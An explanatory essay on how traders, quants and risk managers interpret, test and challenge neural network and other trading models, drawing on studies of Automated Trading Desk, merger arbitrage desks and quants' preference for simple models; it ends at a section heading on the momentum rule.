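# Explaining neural network trading models: how traders and risk managers interpret and challenge them

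## Neural networks that trade, and the people around them

A neural network trading model is a computer program that forecasts prices or chooses orders using a formula its builders fitted to market data. Trading firms, banks and hedge funds use these models to buy and sell shares, futures, currencies and other instruments, often thousands of times a day and without anyone approving each order. The formula may contain thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and its builders often cannot explain why it produced a particular forecast. They still have to decide how much money to trade with it, when to distrust it and when to switch it off.

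Several kinds of staff share those decisions. A quant builds mathematical or statistical models for trading, investment or risk. A trader or portfolio manager is responsible for the profits, and a risk manager monitors how large the losses could become. Interpreting a model means working out what it responds to and why, while challenging it means questioning its output with enough influence to change something as a result. Staff do some of this work with software that produces explanations, and a good deal of it with simpler tools, such as a cap on the position or a test on data not used to build the model.

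### The limit order book

Many of the markets where these models trade keep a limit order book for each instrument, which is a running list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. A small one for a single share might look like this.

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to sell | $20.02 | 400 |
| Best offer | $20.01 | 200 |
| Best bid | $20.00 | 500 |
| Bid to buy | $19.99 | 900 |

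The spread, the gap between the best bid and the best offer, is one cent here, and the midpoint is $20.005. A trader who wants 300 shares at once gets 200 at $20.01 and 100 at $20.02, an average of just over $20.013. The purchase raises the best offer to $20.02 and the midpoint to $20.01. A more patient trader can post a bid at $20.00 and wait behind the 500 shares already there, but may never trade. New orders, cancellations and trades constantly change the book, and traders call this stream the order flow.

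The order book has some forecasting value. In the simplest case, described by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2016) in *A Material Political Economy*, a share's price is more likely to rise than fall if there are many more bids for it than offers. Access to the order book has therefore been valuable. Until the 2000s, the New York Stock Exchange's designated dealers, called "specialists", kept the full book to themselves, and outsiders had to work from the best bid, the best offer and the record of trades.

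### One trade, from data to profit record

MacKenzie studies Automated Trading Desk (ATD), a South Carolina firm that began operations in 1989 and became a pioneer of high-frequency trading, which is very fast and highly automated. Its first system had about 80,000 lines of code. Separate modules took in market data, predicted the price, tracked the shares the firm already held, decided how to trade, sent and cancelled orders, and computed profit and loss in real time. A system built around a neural network needs much the same parts, with the network replacing the module that predicts the price.

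For the share in the table, the network's inputs are numbers that the firm computes from its data feeds: the size of the best bid relative to the best offer, the price change over the last few seconds, and the latest move in stock index futures. Each unit of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The units form layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The final output is a prediction, for example that the midpoint will be $20.025 in thirty seconds, two cents higher than now. ATD also used a thirty-second horizon, though it found that the exact choice did not matter much. The firm has set the weights beforehand by training, which adjusts them little by little to reduce the network's errors on past data.

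The trading system has to decide how to act on each prediction. If the model predicts a midpoint of $20.025 in thirty seconds and the spread is still one cent then, the best bid would be $20.02, so a share bought now at $20.01 would earn one cent, less fees. If the predicted rise were only half a cent, the same purchase would lose money, and the system would do better to post a bid and wait. ATD used a similar rule with one of its later models, which attached a level of certainty to each forecast. The firm's system paid another trader's asking price only when that level was "High Certainty".

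The system then sets the size of the order. Suppose the sizing rule calls for 300 shares, but the firm already holds 800 and its risk limit is 1,000. The system orders only 200, and the execution module buys them at $20.01. The profit record values the shares at $20.00, the price they would fetch if sold immediately, so it starts with a $2 loss. Half a minute later, if the forecast was right, the system sells at $20.02 and the firm has made $2 before fees. The network's forecast explains why the firm bought, but the order was for 200 shares because of a risk limit that a person had set.

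### Who sees what, and who can change it

Titles and powers differ between firms. In a large bank or fund the division is roughly as follows.

| Role | Usually sees | Can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Quant | Data, code, weights, test results | Inputs, network design, training |
| Trader or portfolio manager | Live forecasts, orders, positions, profit and loss | Capital behind the model, trading settings, whether it runs today |
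| Risk manager | Positions and losses across desks, breaches of limits | The limits; can order a desk to cut its position |
| Model validator | Documentation and test results, sometimes code and data | Approval, and the conditions attached to it |
| Senior management | Summaries, profits, incidents | Budgets, overall appetite for risk, who holds which job |

The model validator is the least familiar of these roles. Validators review models that other people built, and their usefulness to the firm depends on whether they can block a model. Small trading firms may not have a validator, and in some firms one person does several of these jobs. At ATD, the people who wrote the algorithms were often both traders and programmers.

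One of them, updating an algorithm in the early 2000s, swapped a plus sign and a minus sign in the part that read the firm's own holdings. The program should have kept those holdings close to zero but instead doubled them repeatedly. He pressed the red button after 52 seconds, by which time, MacKenzie reports, the firm had lost $3 million. ATD previously had risk controls that would have stopped the program sooner, but it had removed them to make the system faster. The trader could see from the position that something was wrong, without an explanation of the pricing model, and he could use the button to stop the program.

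The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB, 2026), whose members are market firms, expects attempts to explain complex models to run into practical limits. It would put more weight on monitoring the models' outputs, with independent controls in proportion to the risk, and it wants coders, traders and managers to be clearly accountable for what the models do. Its members would bear the cost of any stricter duty to explain, which gives them a reason to prefer this approach.

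### Rules from people and rules from data

In *Machine learning and social action in markets*, Borch and Min (2022) distinguish first-generation automated trading systems, which follow rules that people have defined, from second-generation systems, which derive their trading rules from data. They interviewed 213 market participants, 94 of them at firms that used machine learning, and observed a trading firm that specialised in it.

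In ScienceNordic's *Stock markets are facing a major challenge*, the sociologist Christian Borch describes two generations of automated trading. In the first, a trader studies the market and forms an idea, which programmers turn into "if this, then that" rules. For example, if demand for a share suddenly jumps, the system buys, then sells seconds later if the price has risen. In the second, people still choose the type of model and select and clean the data, but training determines what to buy or sell, when, and how much. Borch says a growing number of firms have added second-generation systems, or switched to them entirely, since the mid-2010s.

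ATD's system is an example of human-designed prediction. Its co-founder David Whitcomb, a finance professor, wrote an equation that added up a handful of variables to predict a share's price. In the first version, the coefficients, which set how much each variable counted, were his informed guesses. The most important variable was the price of stock index futures in Chicago, which tended to move slightly before the shares. The system had a mode that switched off every other input.

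When profits from that model shrank, ATD's staff sat with day traders who made their living from slow price updates on Nasdaq and asked them to explain their trades. The traders watched the named dealers on the screen. If Goldman Sachs usually led in a share and had just lowered its bid, other dealers would soon follow, so the traders sold at once. ATD automated this rule, which anyone at the firm could have stated in a sentence. MacKenzie thinks the rule most likely worked because the dealers were also handling large orders for clients, and their quotes revealed those orders. A trader could know the rule without knowing why it worked, but with a second-generation system even the rule may be missing.

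The generations are less distinct than their labels make them sound. ATD's later models drew on around a hundred variables, and one used discriminant analysis, a statistical technique from the 1930s, to estimate whether a price would go up, go down or stay put. Much of the content came from data, but people still controlled the inputs and the form of the equation. A neural network with hand-picked inputs leaves more to the data, because its builders give up control over the form of the rule.

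### Why past performance is a poor test

Before a firm lets a model trade, it runs a backtest, a simulation of how the strategy would have performed on past data. Simulations tend to overstate profits. One in the summer of 1989 convinced Whitcomb that ATD could make money trading on its own account, but he later told MacKenzie that it had "overstated predicted trading profits by 200%". In ATD's first real test, on the electronic market Instinet, the model earned about 2.5 cents a share before costs, but ATD paid commissions of around 4.5 cents. Professional brokers on Instinet also had information that was not on the screen, such as what their clients were about to do, and they bought from ATD when prices were likely to rise. A second test, of 3.2 million shares on the New York exchange in 1990, earned 1.9 cents a share against commissions of 3 cents. The model had predictive power in both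 tests, but the trading lost money after commissions. ATD became profitable only after an investment bank let it trade at close to the bank's own costs, in exchange for roughly three quarters of the profits.

A flexible model can also overfit, which means it learns chance patterns in its training data that will not return. Such a model performs well in the backtest and fails afterwards. Quants usually guard against this with an out-of-sample test, in which they set some data aside, build the model without it, and check whether the performance holds up on that data.

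Testing on reserved data is a weaker safeguard in markets than in, say, image recognition, because the signals are so faint. A rule that correctly predicts a share's direction on 52% of days could be worth a lot of money, but telling it from a coin toss with reasonable confidence (two standard errors) takes about 2,500 days, or ten years of trading. If a team tries 1,000 worthless rules on those ten years of data, about two dozen will score 52% or better by luck. Testing on a fresh ten years would expose nearly all of these, but few firms have twenty years of comparable data. And a team that looks at the reserved data, adjusts the model and looks again has turned that data into training data. Fast trading yields far more observations per day, but neighbouring observations overlap so much that they provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would.

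The data also go out of date. American share prices once moved in steps of at least 6.25 cents, which kept spreads wide and market-making profitable. Whitcomb campaigned for smaller steps and expected spreads to settle at 2.5 or 3 cents. After the switch to one-cent steps was completed in April 2001, spreads on most heavily traded shares fell to one cent almost immediately. Any model fitted to data from 2000 had therefore been trained on market conditions that no longer existed.

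Competitors can also erode a model's profits. ATD's income from its first model on the New York exchange had fallen to almost nothing by 1994. In early 2001 the firm was trading about 55 million shares a day and making close to half a million dollars daily. Its profit of almost 0.9 cents per share was twenty times the rate that MacKenzie's interviewees later regarded as healthy. By 2003 faster competitors had arrived and spreads had narrowed, and ATD lost $16 million that year. Hansen and Borch (2021), in *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine-learning-driven finance*, treat this as a basic property of markets. Participants act on expectations about one another, and their actions change what there is to predict. Unlike a cat in a photograph, which stays the same when a classifier recognises it, a price pattern may well vanish once enough firms trade on it.

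### Three sources of opacity

People inside and outside a trading firm may both say they cannot tell how its model works, but mean different things. In *How the machine 'thinks'*, a 2016 article on machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity.

Secrecy is the simplest of Burrell's three sources of opacity. Hansen and Borch write that firms fiercely guard their source code and academics cannot see it. Someone at the firm could explain the model, or part of it, but has reasons not to. The second source is lack of skill. A portfolio manager with full access to the code may still be unable to read it, though hiring, training or a patient colleague can help. The third is the model itself. A network with a hundred inputs, about as many as ATD's later models used, and two inner layers of 64 units each has 10,689 adjustable numbers. A quant can print them all, but no single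 number stands for "buy when futures rise", because the effect of each depends on the values of many others. Hansen and Borch use the term "critical model uncertainty" for this third kind of opacity, in which people cannot explain how a model reaches its predictions.

A remedy for one kind may not help with another. A supervisor who obtains the code by legal order has overcome the secrecy but still has to make sense of the 10,689 numbers.

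### What would count as an explanation

One way to avoid the third kind is to use an interpretable model, which a person can read directly. Whitcomb's equation was one such model. If the predicted price change is half the futures move plus some multiple of the imbalance in the order book, a trader can work out by hand, in advance, what the model will predict in a given situation, and can object to it.

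Another approach is to keep the complex model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after the model is built. Bianchi (2025), in slides for investment professionals, recommends this as a way to keep the model's predictive power while adding an explanation, partly to defend decisions to compliance staff, regulators and clients. The slides use attribution, which divides a prediction among the model's inputs, in this case by Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out credit. Another post-hoc method uses a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one. With either method, the explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what really produced the output, even if it satisfies the compliance department.

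Researchers can also study what the network's internal units and layers respond to. In more demanding experiments, they alter these internal values and check whether the prediction changes as expected. This approach comes closest to showing how the network produces its predictions, but its results are the hardest to interpret.

Explanations also differ in how much they are meant to cover. For the trade in the example, an attribution might assign 1.2 of the two cents to the futures move, 0.9 to the order book and minus 0.1 to the recent price trend. That suits a compliance officer with a question about one order. A portfolio manager deciding whether to double the capital needs to know what the strategy does in general and when it will stop working. Li, Turkington and Yazdani (2020), in *Beyond the Black Box*, address the general question by splitting a model's predictions into a linear part,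 in which the forecast moves in proportion to an input, a non-linear part, and an interaction part, in which the effect of one input depends on another. They measure how well each part predicts and call the result the model's fingerprint. In a case study, they compared the fingerprints of neural networks and other kinds of machine learning models. A portfolio manager could learn from a fingerprint that a network's success depends mostly on interactions, which are hard to check by eye, but it would do little to explain a single trade such as the order for 200 shares.

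### How many firms trade this way

Published figures on neural networks in trading are harder to find than figures on "AI" in finance. The highest numbers come from the Netherlands, home to several large proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money. AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*, a 2023 notice from the Dutch markets supervisor, reports that 80% to 100% of the algorithms at four such firms relied on machine learning, for liquid and standardised instruments such as futures and shares. The underlying study, AFM's *Machine Learning in Algorithmic Trading* (2023), found that the firms mainly trained models to predict prices from order book data and put performance ahead of explainability. However, four firms may not represent the industry, and machine learning includes methods much simpler than neural networks.

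More recent surveys are broader and vaguer. In AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026), 53% of 323 institutions used AI or planned to within a year. Use was highest among large asset managers and proprietary traders, at up to 75%, and the traders used it to forecast prices, tune strategies and handle information. *The Use of AI by Financial Market Participants in France* (2026), from the French supervisor AMF, describes steady growth in AI use based on 100 responses, but the respondents included listed companies, law firms and audit firms, so the survey is a poor guide to trading desks. An undated article in the trade magazine Global Trading cites studies in which most algorithmic trading at banks and large market makers still ran on fairly transparent rules, while many big proprietary firms were moving to machine learning.

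There is even less evidence on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Money.bg's *Защо трейдърите тайно градят AI империи за стотици милиони*, a Bulgarian article relaying a report from the newsletter Fintech Blueprint, states that the trading firm XTX Markets has more than 25,000 graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, and runs deep learning models on them. If that is right, at least one large firm has made the technique central. The article does not establish what fraction of XTX's orders a neural network determines, or whether its competitors do the same.

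Nobody outside the firms seems to know how many neural networks are trading live, or how much money is behind them. The firms have little reason to publish these figures, since a rival could use them. Outsiders cannot work them out from public market data either. MacKenzie found that such data do not show even whether a given order came from a high-frequency trading firm.

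## An arbitrage desk that used rival bets to question its own models

Market data rarely show who sent an order, but prices reflect what other traders believe, so a trader can use them to look for mistakes in a model. Merger traders at a large New York investment bank routinely did this around 2000. They had built their own spreadsheets and databases, so they knew the assumptions behind each estimate and could question them one at a time.

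### Ten desks in one room

In *Tools of the Trade*, Beunza and Stark (2004) present an ethnography of the bank, which they give the invented name International Securities. They watched traders at work during sixty half-day visits over more than two years, sitting between them at three of the room's ten desks. In the last year they had their own desk, computer and telephone. Their fieldwork at the bank ran from autumn 1999 to spring 2003.

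International Securities had a trading room of 160 people in Lower Manhattan, many of whom worked in arbitrage. In the textbook example, an arbitrageur buys gold in London and sells it in New York when the New York price is higher by more than the cost of transport. The firm's arbitrage desks looked for less obvious relations between prices, and each desk specialised in one of them.

| Desk | Relation its traders bet on | Main tools |
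|---|---|---|
| Merger arbitrage | The share price of a takeover target will converge on the value of the offer | Charts of the gap between the two companies' prices |
| Index arbitrage | An index future will converge on the price of the shares in the index | Very fast data connections |
| Convertible bond arbitrage | A bond that its holder can swap for shares is worth an ordinary bond plus an option | Valuation models |
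| Statistical arbitrage | The ten-day moving average of share prices reverts to the mean | Automated trading programs, gauges of order speed |

Traders tried to remove every risk except the one their desk understood. When the acquirer pays in shares, a merger trader typically buys the target's shares and shorts the acquirer's, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. If the acquirer is a biotech company, the trader can also buy a biotech index to offset sector-wide movements. The remaining position is close to a pure bet on whether the merger will happen.

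No two traders had the same screens. Stan, who executed arbitrage trades for clients, watched a window of sixty shares that he considered representative of their industries. He had also programmed spreadsheet cells to turn cyan when a client's conditions for a trade were met. These tools made his work faster but narrowed what he could see. For instance, if an airline in his window were taken over, its price would follow the terms of the deal and no longer represent the airline industry. Stan said he checked with other traders "all the time" because they all had different information.

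Bob, the manager of the room, arranged the seating to make this easy. He banned stacked monitors so that traders could see one another, and gave programmers desks as large as the traders'. He moved people every six months on average because he had noticed that traders who had sat together kept cooperating after they moved apart. He had a well-furnished office but preferred an ordinary desk in the middle of the room.

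One trade from January 2001 depended on this arrangement. Investors Group was buying Mackenzie Financial and offered its shareholders a choice of cash or shares. The cash was worth more, but Josh, who ran the special situations desk, expected some of Mackenzie's directors and managers to refuse it because selling out would look bad. His desk could borrow their stock, take the cash, buy shares back and keep the difference. The plan would lose money if few other shareholders chose cash, so Josh had to predict what they would do. He looked up the twenty largest holders on his Bloomberg terminal. The hedge funds among them were hard to predict, so he shouted across to the merger traders opposite, who were working on the same deal, to ask what they were choosing. They were taking cash, and he correctly assumed that merger traders at other firms would do the same.

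Beunza and Stark conclude that calculation in the room was spread across people, instruments and desks. This helped anyone trying to challenge a model, because someone with a different model was always within earshot. But those colleagues worked for the same bank, and the merger desk also wanted to know what its competitors thought.

### Turning a price into a probability

In *From dissonance to resonance*, Beunza and Stark (2012) follow the merger desk through the morning of 27 March 2003. The evening before, Career Education Corporation had announced that it would buy Whitman Education Group, a smaller competitor. Oswald, the analyst, listened to the companies' presentation and wrote up the terms. The two traders, Max and Anthony, typed data into separate spreadsheets to catch each other's errors. They already had thirty-one deals on their summary sheet.

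They then discussed what could stop the merger. Max asked about regulatory approval and accreditation. He also noticed a drop in summer sales, which Oswald attributed to the school holidays. Max recalled that the share price of Edison Schools, another education company, had collapsed amid accusations of corruption. He looked the company up in a database he had built of the desk's past deals. Career was much larger than Whitman, so he did not expect financing problems. Shortly after trading in Whitman opened at $13.95, he bid $13.60 for 10,000 shares. The spread, the gap between the target's price and the value of the offer, was 10%.

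So far the desk had worked from its own information. Max took some care to keep it that way, and had objected when Bob proposed seating him near the salespeople, who spent their days telling clients that mergers would go through. The traders compared their view with the market's only after they had formed it.

A simplified deal shows how the comparison works. Suppose a buyer offers $50 a share for a company, the shares would fall to $40 if the deal failed, and they now trade at $48. Ignoring interest and time, the price is an average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If *p* is the probability that the deal completes, then 48 = 50*p* + 40(1 − *p*), which gives

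*p* = (48 − 40) / (50 − 40) = 80%.

Traders call this the implied probability and the calculation "backing out". A desk that puts the chance at 95% values the share at $49.50 and expects to earn $1.50 on each one it buys. But it earns $2 if the deal completes and loses $8 if the deal fails. If the market's 80% is right, the expected profit is zero. Before buying many shares, the desk needs to know why the market's estimate is fifteen points lower.

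Rivals may have found an obstacle that the desk missed, or they may not have looked at the deal yet. The conversion from price to probability may also be wrong. If the shares would fall only to $44 on failure, the $48 price implies a 67% chance of completion, and if they would fall to $30, it implies 90%. If holding the shares until completion costs 2% in interest, traders need an average of $48.96 back to break even, which raises the implied probability from 80% to about 90% and removes most of the gap. The typical formula that Beunza and Stark list for the merger desk in their earlier paper leaves out the failure price. With these numbers it would give 48/50, or 96%, so the desk would see no gap to explain.

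Beunza and Stark name two conditions for reading a price this way. The spread must move mainly because of news about the merger, and rival arbitrageurs must already have compared the price with what they know and traded on the difference. When both hold, a sudden change is a useful warning. The desk was also trading HSBC's purchase of the American lender Household International, at 0.535 HSBC shares for each Household share. On Max's chart of that spread, two spikes interrupted a long decline. The first, in November 2002, came from doubts about whether HSBC was financially sound, and the second, in March 2003, followed news that Household was shredding documents. A trader who had thought of neither problem could have noticed the spikes and looked for their causes.

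By noon the spread on Whitman was still 10%, and Max asked the others, "Are we missing something?" They searched a news database that included local papers and found nothing new. Anthony then phoned the broker who handled orders for Whitman at the exchange, who told him that nobody was really hedging the stock. Max took this to mean that other arbitrageurs had overlooked the deal. The second condition had failed, so the wide spread did not reflect a professional opinion about the merger. He had Anthony buy another 10,000 shares, carefully, to avoid raising the price and alerting competitors. The merger closed on 1 July 2003, and the desk earned an annualised 17%.

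Beunza and Stark call the practice reflexive modelling. The traders estimate a probability and work out from the price what their rivals must believe. If the two differ, they look for something they missed. The search can lead them to distrust the market's estimate instead of their own, as it did with Whitman. A trader who followed the crowd would have sold at the first sign of disagreement. Beunza and Stark claim that reflexive modelling improves returns, which is plausible, but they do not compare the desk with one that skipped the check, and a single profitable merger is weak evidence.

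### The missing field in the GE-Honeywell merger

The same check can make traders more confident in a mistake. In 2001 General Electric was trying to buy Honeywell, and arbitrageurs across Wall Street expected the deal to go through. The European Commission had never blocked a merger that US regulators had approved. In late February the business press began reporting opposition from Mario Monti, the European competition commissioner, but the spread barely moved. On 12 June the Commission declared its firm opposition, which ended the deal, and Honeywell's shares fell by more than 10%.

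Beunza and Stark put the arbitrageurs' losses at more than $2.8 billion in one passage and at $2.9 billion in another. Their table gives $2,798 million in 2004 dollars, the largest loss of the fifteen merger arbitrage disasters it covers. They took the figure from a 2007 paper by Officer, who multiplied the total loss on the shares by 53%, the proportion that arbitrageurs had reported holding. That percentage comes from the first quarterly filing after the bid, so the estimate doesn't account for arbitrageurs' later trades.

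International Securities lost $6 million. Bob later told the researchers that "everyone's database lacked a field, and the field was 'European regulatory denial'". Checking the market's opinion could not reveal the omission, because the traders behind it had the same gap in their databases.

The simplified deal shows why. Suppose every desk estimates a 95% chance of completion, but all have overlooked a regulator who lowers the true chance to 75%. They buy until the price reaches $49.50, which implies 95%. Each desk then checks its estimate against the market and is reassured by the match, although the share is worth only $47.50. A desk that buys more at $49.50 gains 50 cents a share if the deal completes and loses $9.50 if it fails.

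Beunza and Stark call this resonance, in contrast to the dissonance that sent Max back to the databases in the Whitman deal. Resonance requires the traders' models to share a blind spot, but it doesn't require herding, since every trader may have reached the mistaken estimate independently. Some investors profited from resonance. The hedge fund Atticus Global bet against mergers when other arbitrageurs were most confident and made 10% on GE-Honeywell, according to a *Financial Times* report that Beunza and Stark cite.

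The account of the shared omission is convincing, but there is less evidence that checking the spread made the losses much worse. Beunza and Stark were not in the room when the deal collapsed and relied on later interviews. Bob recalled telling Max to raise the position from four million to six million, and they attribute the increase to the reassuring spread. But in the words they quote, Bob says the database fields were fine and does not mention the spread. Max agreed with their explanation when they put it to him, which is weaker support than if he had offered it himself. Even if they are right, Bob's figures suggest that most of the loss came from the original mistake, because the desk would have lost about $4 million without the increase.

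### Seven options traders and a program called the scanner

Merger traders at International Securities could read their own models and could often find out who else was trading. By 2019 some traders were less able to do either. For *Why would you buy an electric car on Jetski Friday?*, Souleles (2021) spent two weeks in February 2019 and two in May with seven options traders at an American firm he calls TradeCo. He sat with them for nine or ten hours a day, typing what they said, and collected about 1,000 pages of notes.

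The seven were market-makers, who offer both to buy and to sell and try to profit from the difference between the two prices. They traded options on 40 to 60 companies. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a fixed date. A program called the scanner looked for opportunities based on how the traders valued each share and who they thought was trading against them. It appeared on their monitors as a small grid of plain text, and they used it routinely.

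Souleles's book *Whoosh Goes the Market* describes a team at a large trading firm whose traders worked with glitch-prone automated systems and were suspicious of machine learning. The traders did not always understand what their systems were doing. One of them, Brandon, complained that he could not stop buying a product linked to market volatility and added, "I really don't even understand how we do these trades." Souleles presents this as a sign that the people in charge of automated trades may have been losing control of them, but it was a single remark on a bad day and could also have been ordinary grumbling.

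Most of the frustration in the 2021 article concerns the market. Jeff, who led the group, thought Tesla was badly overvalued at around $300 a share, and Brandon valued it at $100. Jeff had looked for reasons the market might disagree and had mostly found more reasons to bet against the company: long waits for repairs, a shortage of spare parts, and allegations that it was booking repair costs as investment. The price hardly reacted to bad news. He suspected a handful of people controlled most of the trading in the stock, but he did not know who they were or why they were buying, whereas Max had settled a similar question with one telephone call.

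The traders also believed that news about interest rates or trade wars moved index futures first, and that automated trading then moved individual shares, regardless of what was happening at the companies themselves. They did not fully understand how this worked. The group had T-shirts printed for "Jetski Fridays", when an official's soothing words could lift the whole market and, as they joked, retired Americans could sell their shares to buy a jetski. If the traders were right about index futures, the first of Beunza and Stark's two conditions is weakened, because a share price that moves with the whole market is a poor guide to what anyone thinks of the company.

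The traders eventually turned to a large debt payment that Tesla had due on 1 March. A three-week straddle, a pair of options that pays off if the share moves far enough in either direction, cost $15, so a buyer would need a move of more than 5% before the options expired. Brandon took the low price to mean that the market expected nothing to happen, and suggested that this might be the trade. He was inferring his rivals' beliefs from an options price, much as the merger desk did from a share price. The debt payment also gave the traders a definite event on a known date, unlike the question of what Tesla was worth.

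After a long, weary argument, the traders risked about $500,000 on a bet against Tesla around the date of its debt payment. Tesla paid, but its shares fell by about $40 shortly afterwards, and Souleles thinks the traders probably made money. By autumn 2021 the shares had reached $1,200.

Souleles argues that automation had alienated the traders from their markets, in Marx's sense that workers lose control over the process and product of their work. But he also says that technology alone cannot explain how they priced Tesla, and his record supports this. Much of Jeff's unhappiness came from holding a strong opinion that kept losing money. Traders held such opinions long before automation, and some of them were simply wrong about the company.

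### When nobody can read the model

If the merger desk had used a neural network to arrive at its 95%, it could still have compared that estimate with the market's 80%, because the comparison needs only the two figures. Finding the reason for the difference would have been harder. When Max learned that Household was shredding documents, he could check whether his own estimate allowed for a scandal and lower it if not. With a network trained on past mergers and news reports, he would not have known whether the output already reflected the shredding, so he might have counted the same risk twice if he lowered the estimate himself.

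The GE-Honeywell mistake would also be harder to correct with a neural network. Once the deal had failed, Bob could identify the missing field, and a desk could add it to its database. A second-generation system, like those at the firm Borch and Min observed, derives its rules from past data. Before June 2001, those data contained no merger that US regulators had approved but European regulators had blocked, so the network would have had no example to learn from. The staff would also have had no list of assumptions to check for a gap.

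Even this comparison is much less informative for very fast trading. A network that forecasts a share's price thirty seconds ahead is useful only when it disagrees with the current price, so traders cannot treat disagreement as a warning. There is also no outside event, such as a completed merger, to show whether the forecast was right. Traders can only check, over many trades, whether prices moved as predicted.

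Other checks at International Securities required no understanding of the model. Tom, a statistical arbitrage trader, compared his program to a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, so he needed to flip it very often. The program followed rules written by people, but he supervised it mostly from the outside. One gauge on his screen showed whether prices were still arriving. If they stopped, the program would treat old prices as current and identify opportunities that did not exist. Human traders at another bank made the same mistake when a fault at the data company Reuters delayed share prices but not futures prices. The market was rising, so shares looked cheap and they bought heavily. Tom and his colleagues had up-to-date prices and sold, making $2 million in an hour.

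Tom also listened to the desks around him. If he heard "screams of agony", he considered switching the program off even when all his indicators were green. Listening this way would work just as well with a neural network, provided that enough people nearby still traded by hand and had reason for alarm.

A manager can also make it a rule not to enlarge a position when the only reason to do so is that the market agrees with the model. By Bob's figures, that rule would have saved about $2 million on GE-Honeywell, and he could have applied it without knowing how anyone had arrived at the estimate.

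Management also guarded against shared blind spots among the room's four statistical arbitrage programs. It seated their traders apart and discouraged them from talking to one another, so that the programs would not drift towards the same pattern of profits and losses. A firm can check for shared blind spots even in models that nobody can read, by seeing whether they tend to lose money on the same days. This check relies on past losses, however, and would not have warned of GE-Honeywell, because the missing field had not cost anyone money until June 2001.

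## Quants who keep their models simple

Tom watched a program that was already running, but a quant can also act earlier, by limiting how complicated a model becomes. For *The virtue of simplicity*, Hansen (2020) interviewed quants who were applying machine learning to financial problems and found that they treated simplicity as a working rule. They particularly liked Ockham's razor, the principle of adding nothing unnecessary. A quant who follows it adds another input or layer only when the simpler model falls short. In Hansen's account, this makes the modelling process easier to predict and control, which makes it easier to hold someone accountable for the result.

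The quants Hansen studied were also in a hurry. At an industry conference he attended in London in spring 2018, a data scientist from a Dutch clearing bank presented a model for detecting anomalies in financial data. It was the first model at the event that was ready for use, and the audience was excited. When someone asked why the team had run so few tests, the presenter replied, "Because it works. And I have deadlines too!" A simple model suits people working to deadlines because there is less to test.

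### What quants mean by a feel for a model

The quants Hansen studied did not expect to explain every detail of a learning algorithm. They spoke of having a "feel" for a model, meaning they understood its basic logic and could interpret its output.

The order book network described earlier has 10,689 adjustable numbers. A quant familiar with it might know that it usually predicts a rise when futures go up and bids outnumber offers, and that a two-cent forecast is unusually large. If the network predicted a two-cent rise while futures were falling, the quant would suspect a fault in the data.

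A quant's feel for a model comes from cases they have already seen, so it may be wrong about unusual ones. They can test it by writing down what they expect the model to predict for a few unusual inputs, then running the model and comparing. The quant's understanding also matters to managers, who may refuse to trade a model that its builders cannot explain.

Hansen analyses the quants' work with the theory of distributed cognition, which treats thinking as something people do together with tools and with one another. Beunza and Stark described the trading room in similar terms. According to Hansen, machine learning lets financiers take opportunities they would otherwise miss, but it brings some unavoidable complexity that they have to make sense of and control. On this view, quants keep their models simple so that people can still do their part of the thinking.

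The interviews in *The Virtue of Simplicity* (2020) are good evidence of what quants aim for. They are weaker evidence of what quants do under a deadline, and they do not show that simpler models make more money.

### Simple to read, or hard to overfit

Quants keep their models simple to limit overfitting and to keep them explainable. These goals often go together, but a firm can achieve either without the other.

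Anyone can understand the rule "buy when the average price over the last *S* days is above the average over the last *L* days". But a team that tries every pair of lengths up to 200 days has tested 19,900 versions. Although many are nearly identical, the best one will still look better on past data than it really is, and it may be badly overfit.

Suppose a quant trains 100 copies of the order book network from different random starting weights and averages their forecasts. Each copy learns somewhat different chance patterns, and averaging cancels some of them out. The combined model will usually overfit less than a single network, but it has more than a million adjustable numbers.

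Counting those numbers is therefore a poor way to judge the risk of overfitting. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, prefer effective degrees of freedom, which measures how strongly a model's fitted values respond to the data. It accounts for shrinkage, a penalty that pushes coefficients towards zero during fitting. A regression with 15 inputs and no penalty has 16 effective degrees of freedom, one for each coefficient and one for the average. A regression with 1,000 inputs and an enormous penalty has only one, because the penalty leaves only the average. The smaller regression is easier to read but can overfit much more.

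### Twelve thousand coefficients from twelve months of data

A much-discussed group of papers rejects the preference for models with few parameters. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) claim that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations.

Their test case is the monthly return of the US stock market from 1926 to 2020. They start with 15 predictors, including dividend ratios, interest rates, inflation and last month's return. To make a new feature, they multiply each predictor by a random number, add up the results and pass the sum through a sine or cosine. They can make any number of features this way, and they go up to 12,000. The result is a two-layer neural network in which the first layer's weights stay random and training sets only the second layer's. Each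 month they fit the network to the previous twelve months, forecast the next month's return, and scale their investment in the market to the forecast.

With 12,000 coefficients and twelve observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly. The method picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. A simple example shows why this need not lead to very poor predictions. Suppose the training data cover a single month, in which the market returned 2% and every feature equalled 1.

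| Number of features | Smallest coefficients that fit exactly | Typical size of forecast in an unrelated month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.5 each | 1% |
| 100 | 0.02 each | 0.2% |

In the unrelated month, each feature is +1 or −1 at random, so with many features the small coefficients mostly cancel out. The largest model fits its training data perfectly but makes only small bets when the new month looks nothing like the old one.

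When a model has about as many features as observations, its forecasts can swing wildly, because only one set of coefficients fits the data exactly and it may contain huge values. Adding more features makes the forecasts steadier again. Statisticians call this pattern double descent because the forecast error falls, jumps and then falls again.

In *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2025) report an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 for the largest models. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the interest on cash, divided by its volatility. They find that most of the gain is beyond what an investor would have earned by holding the market. They report the same pattern in bonds, commodities, currencies and foreign shares, and advise analysts choosing the number of features, P, to "use the largest P you can compute".

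### The momentum rule inside the model

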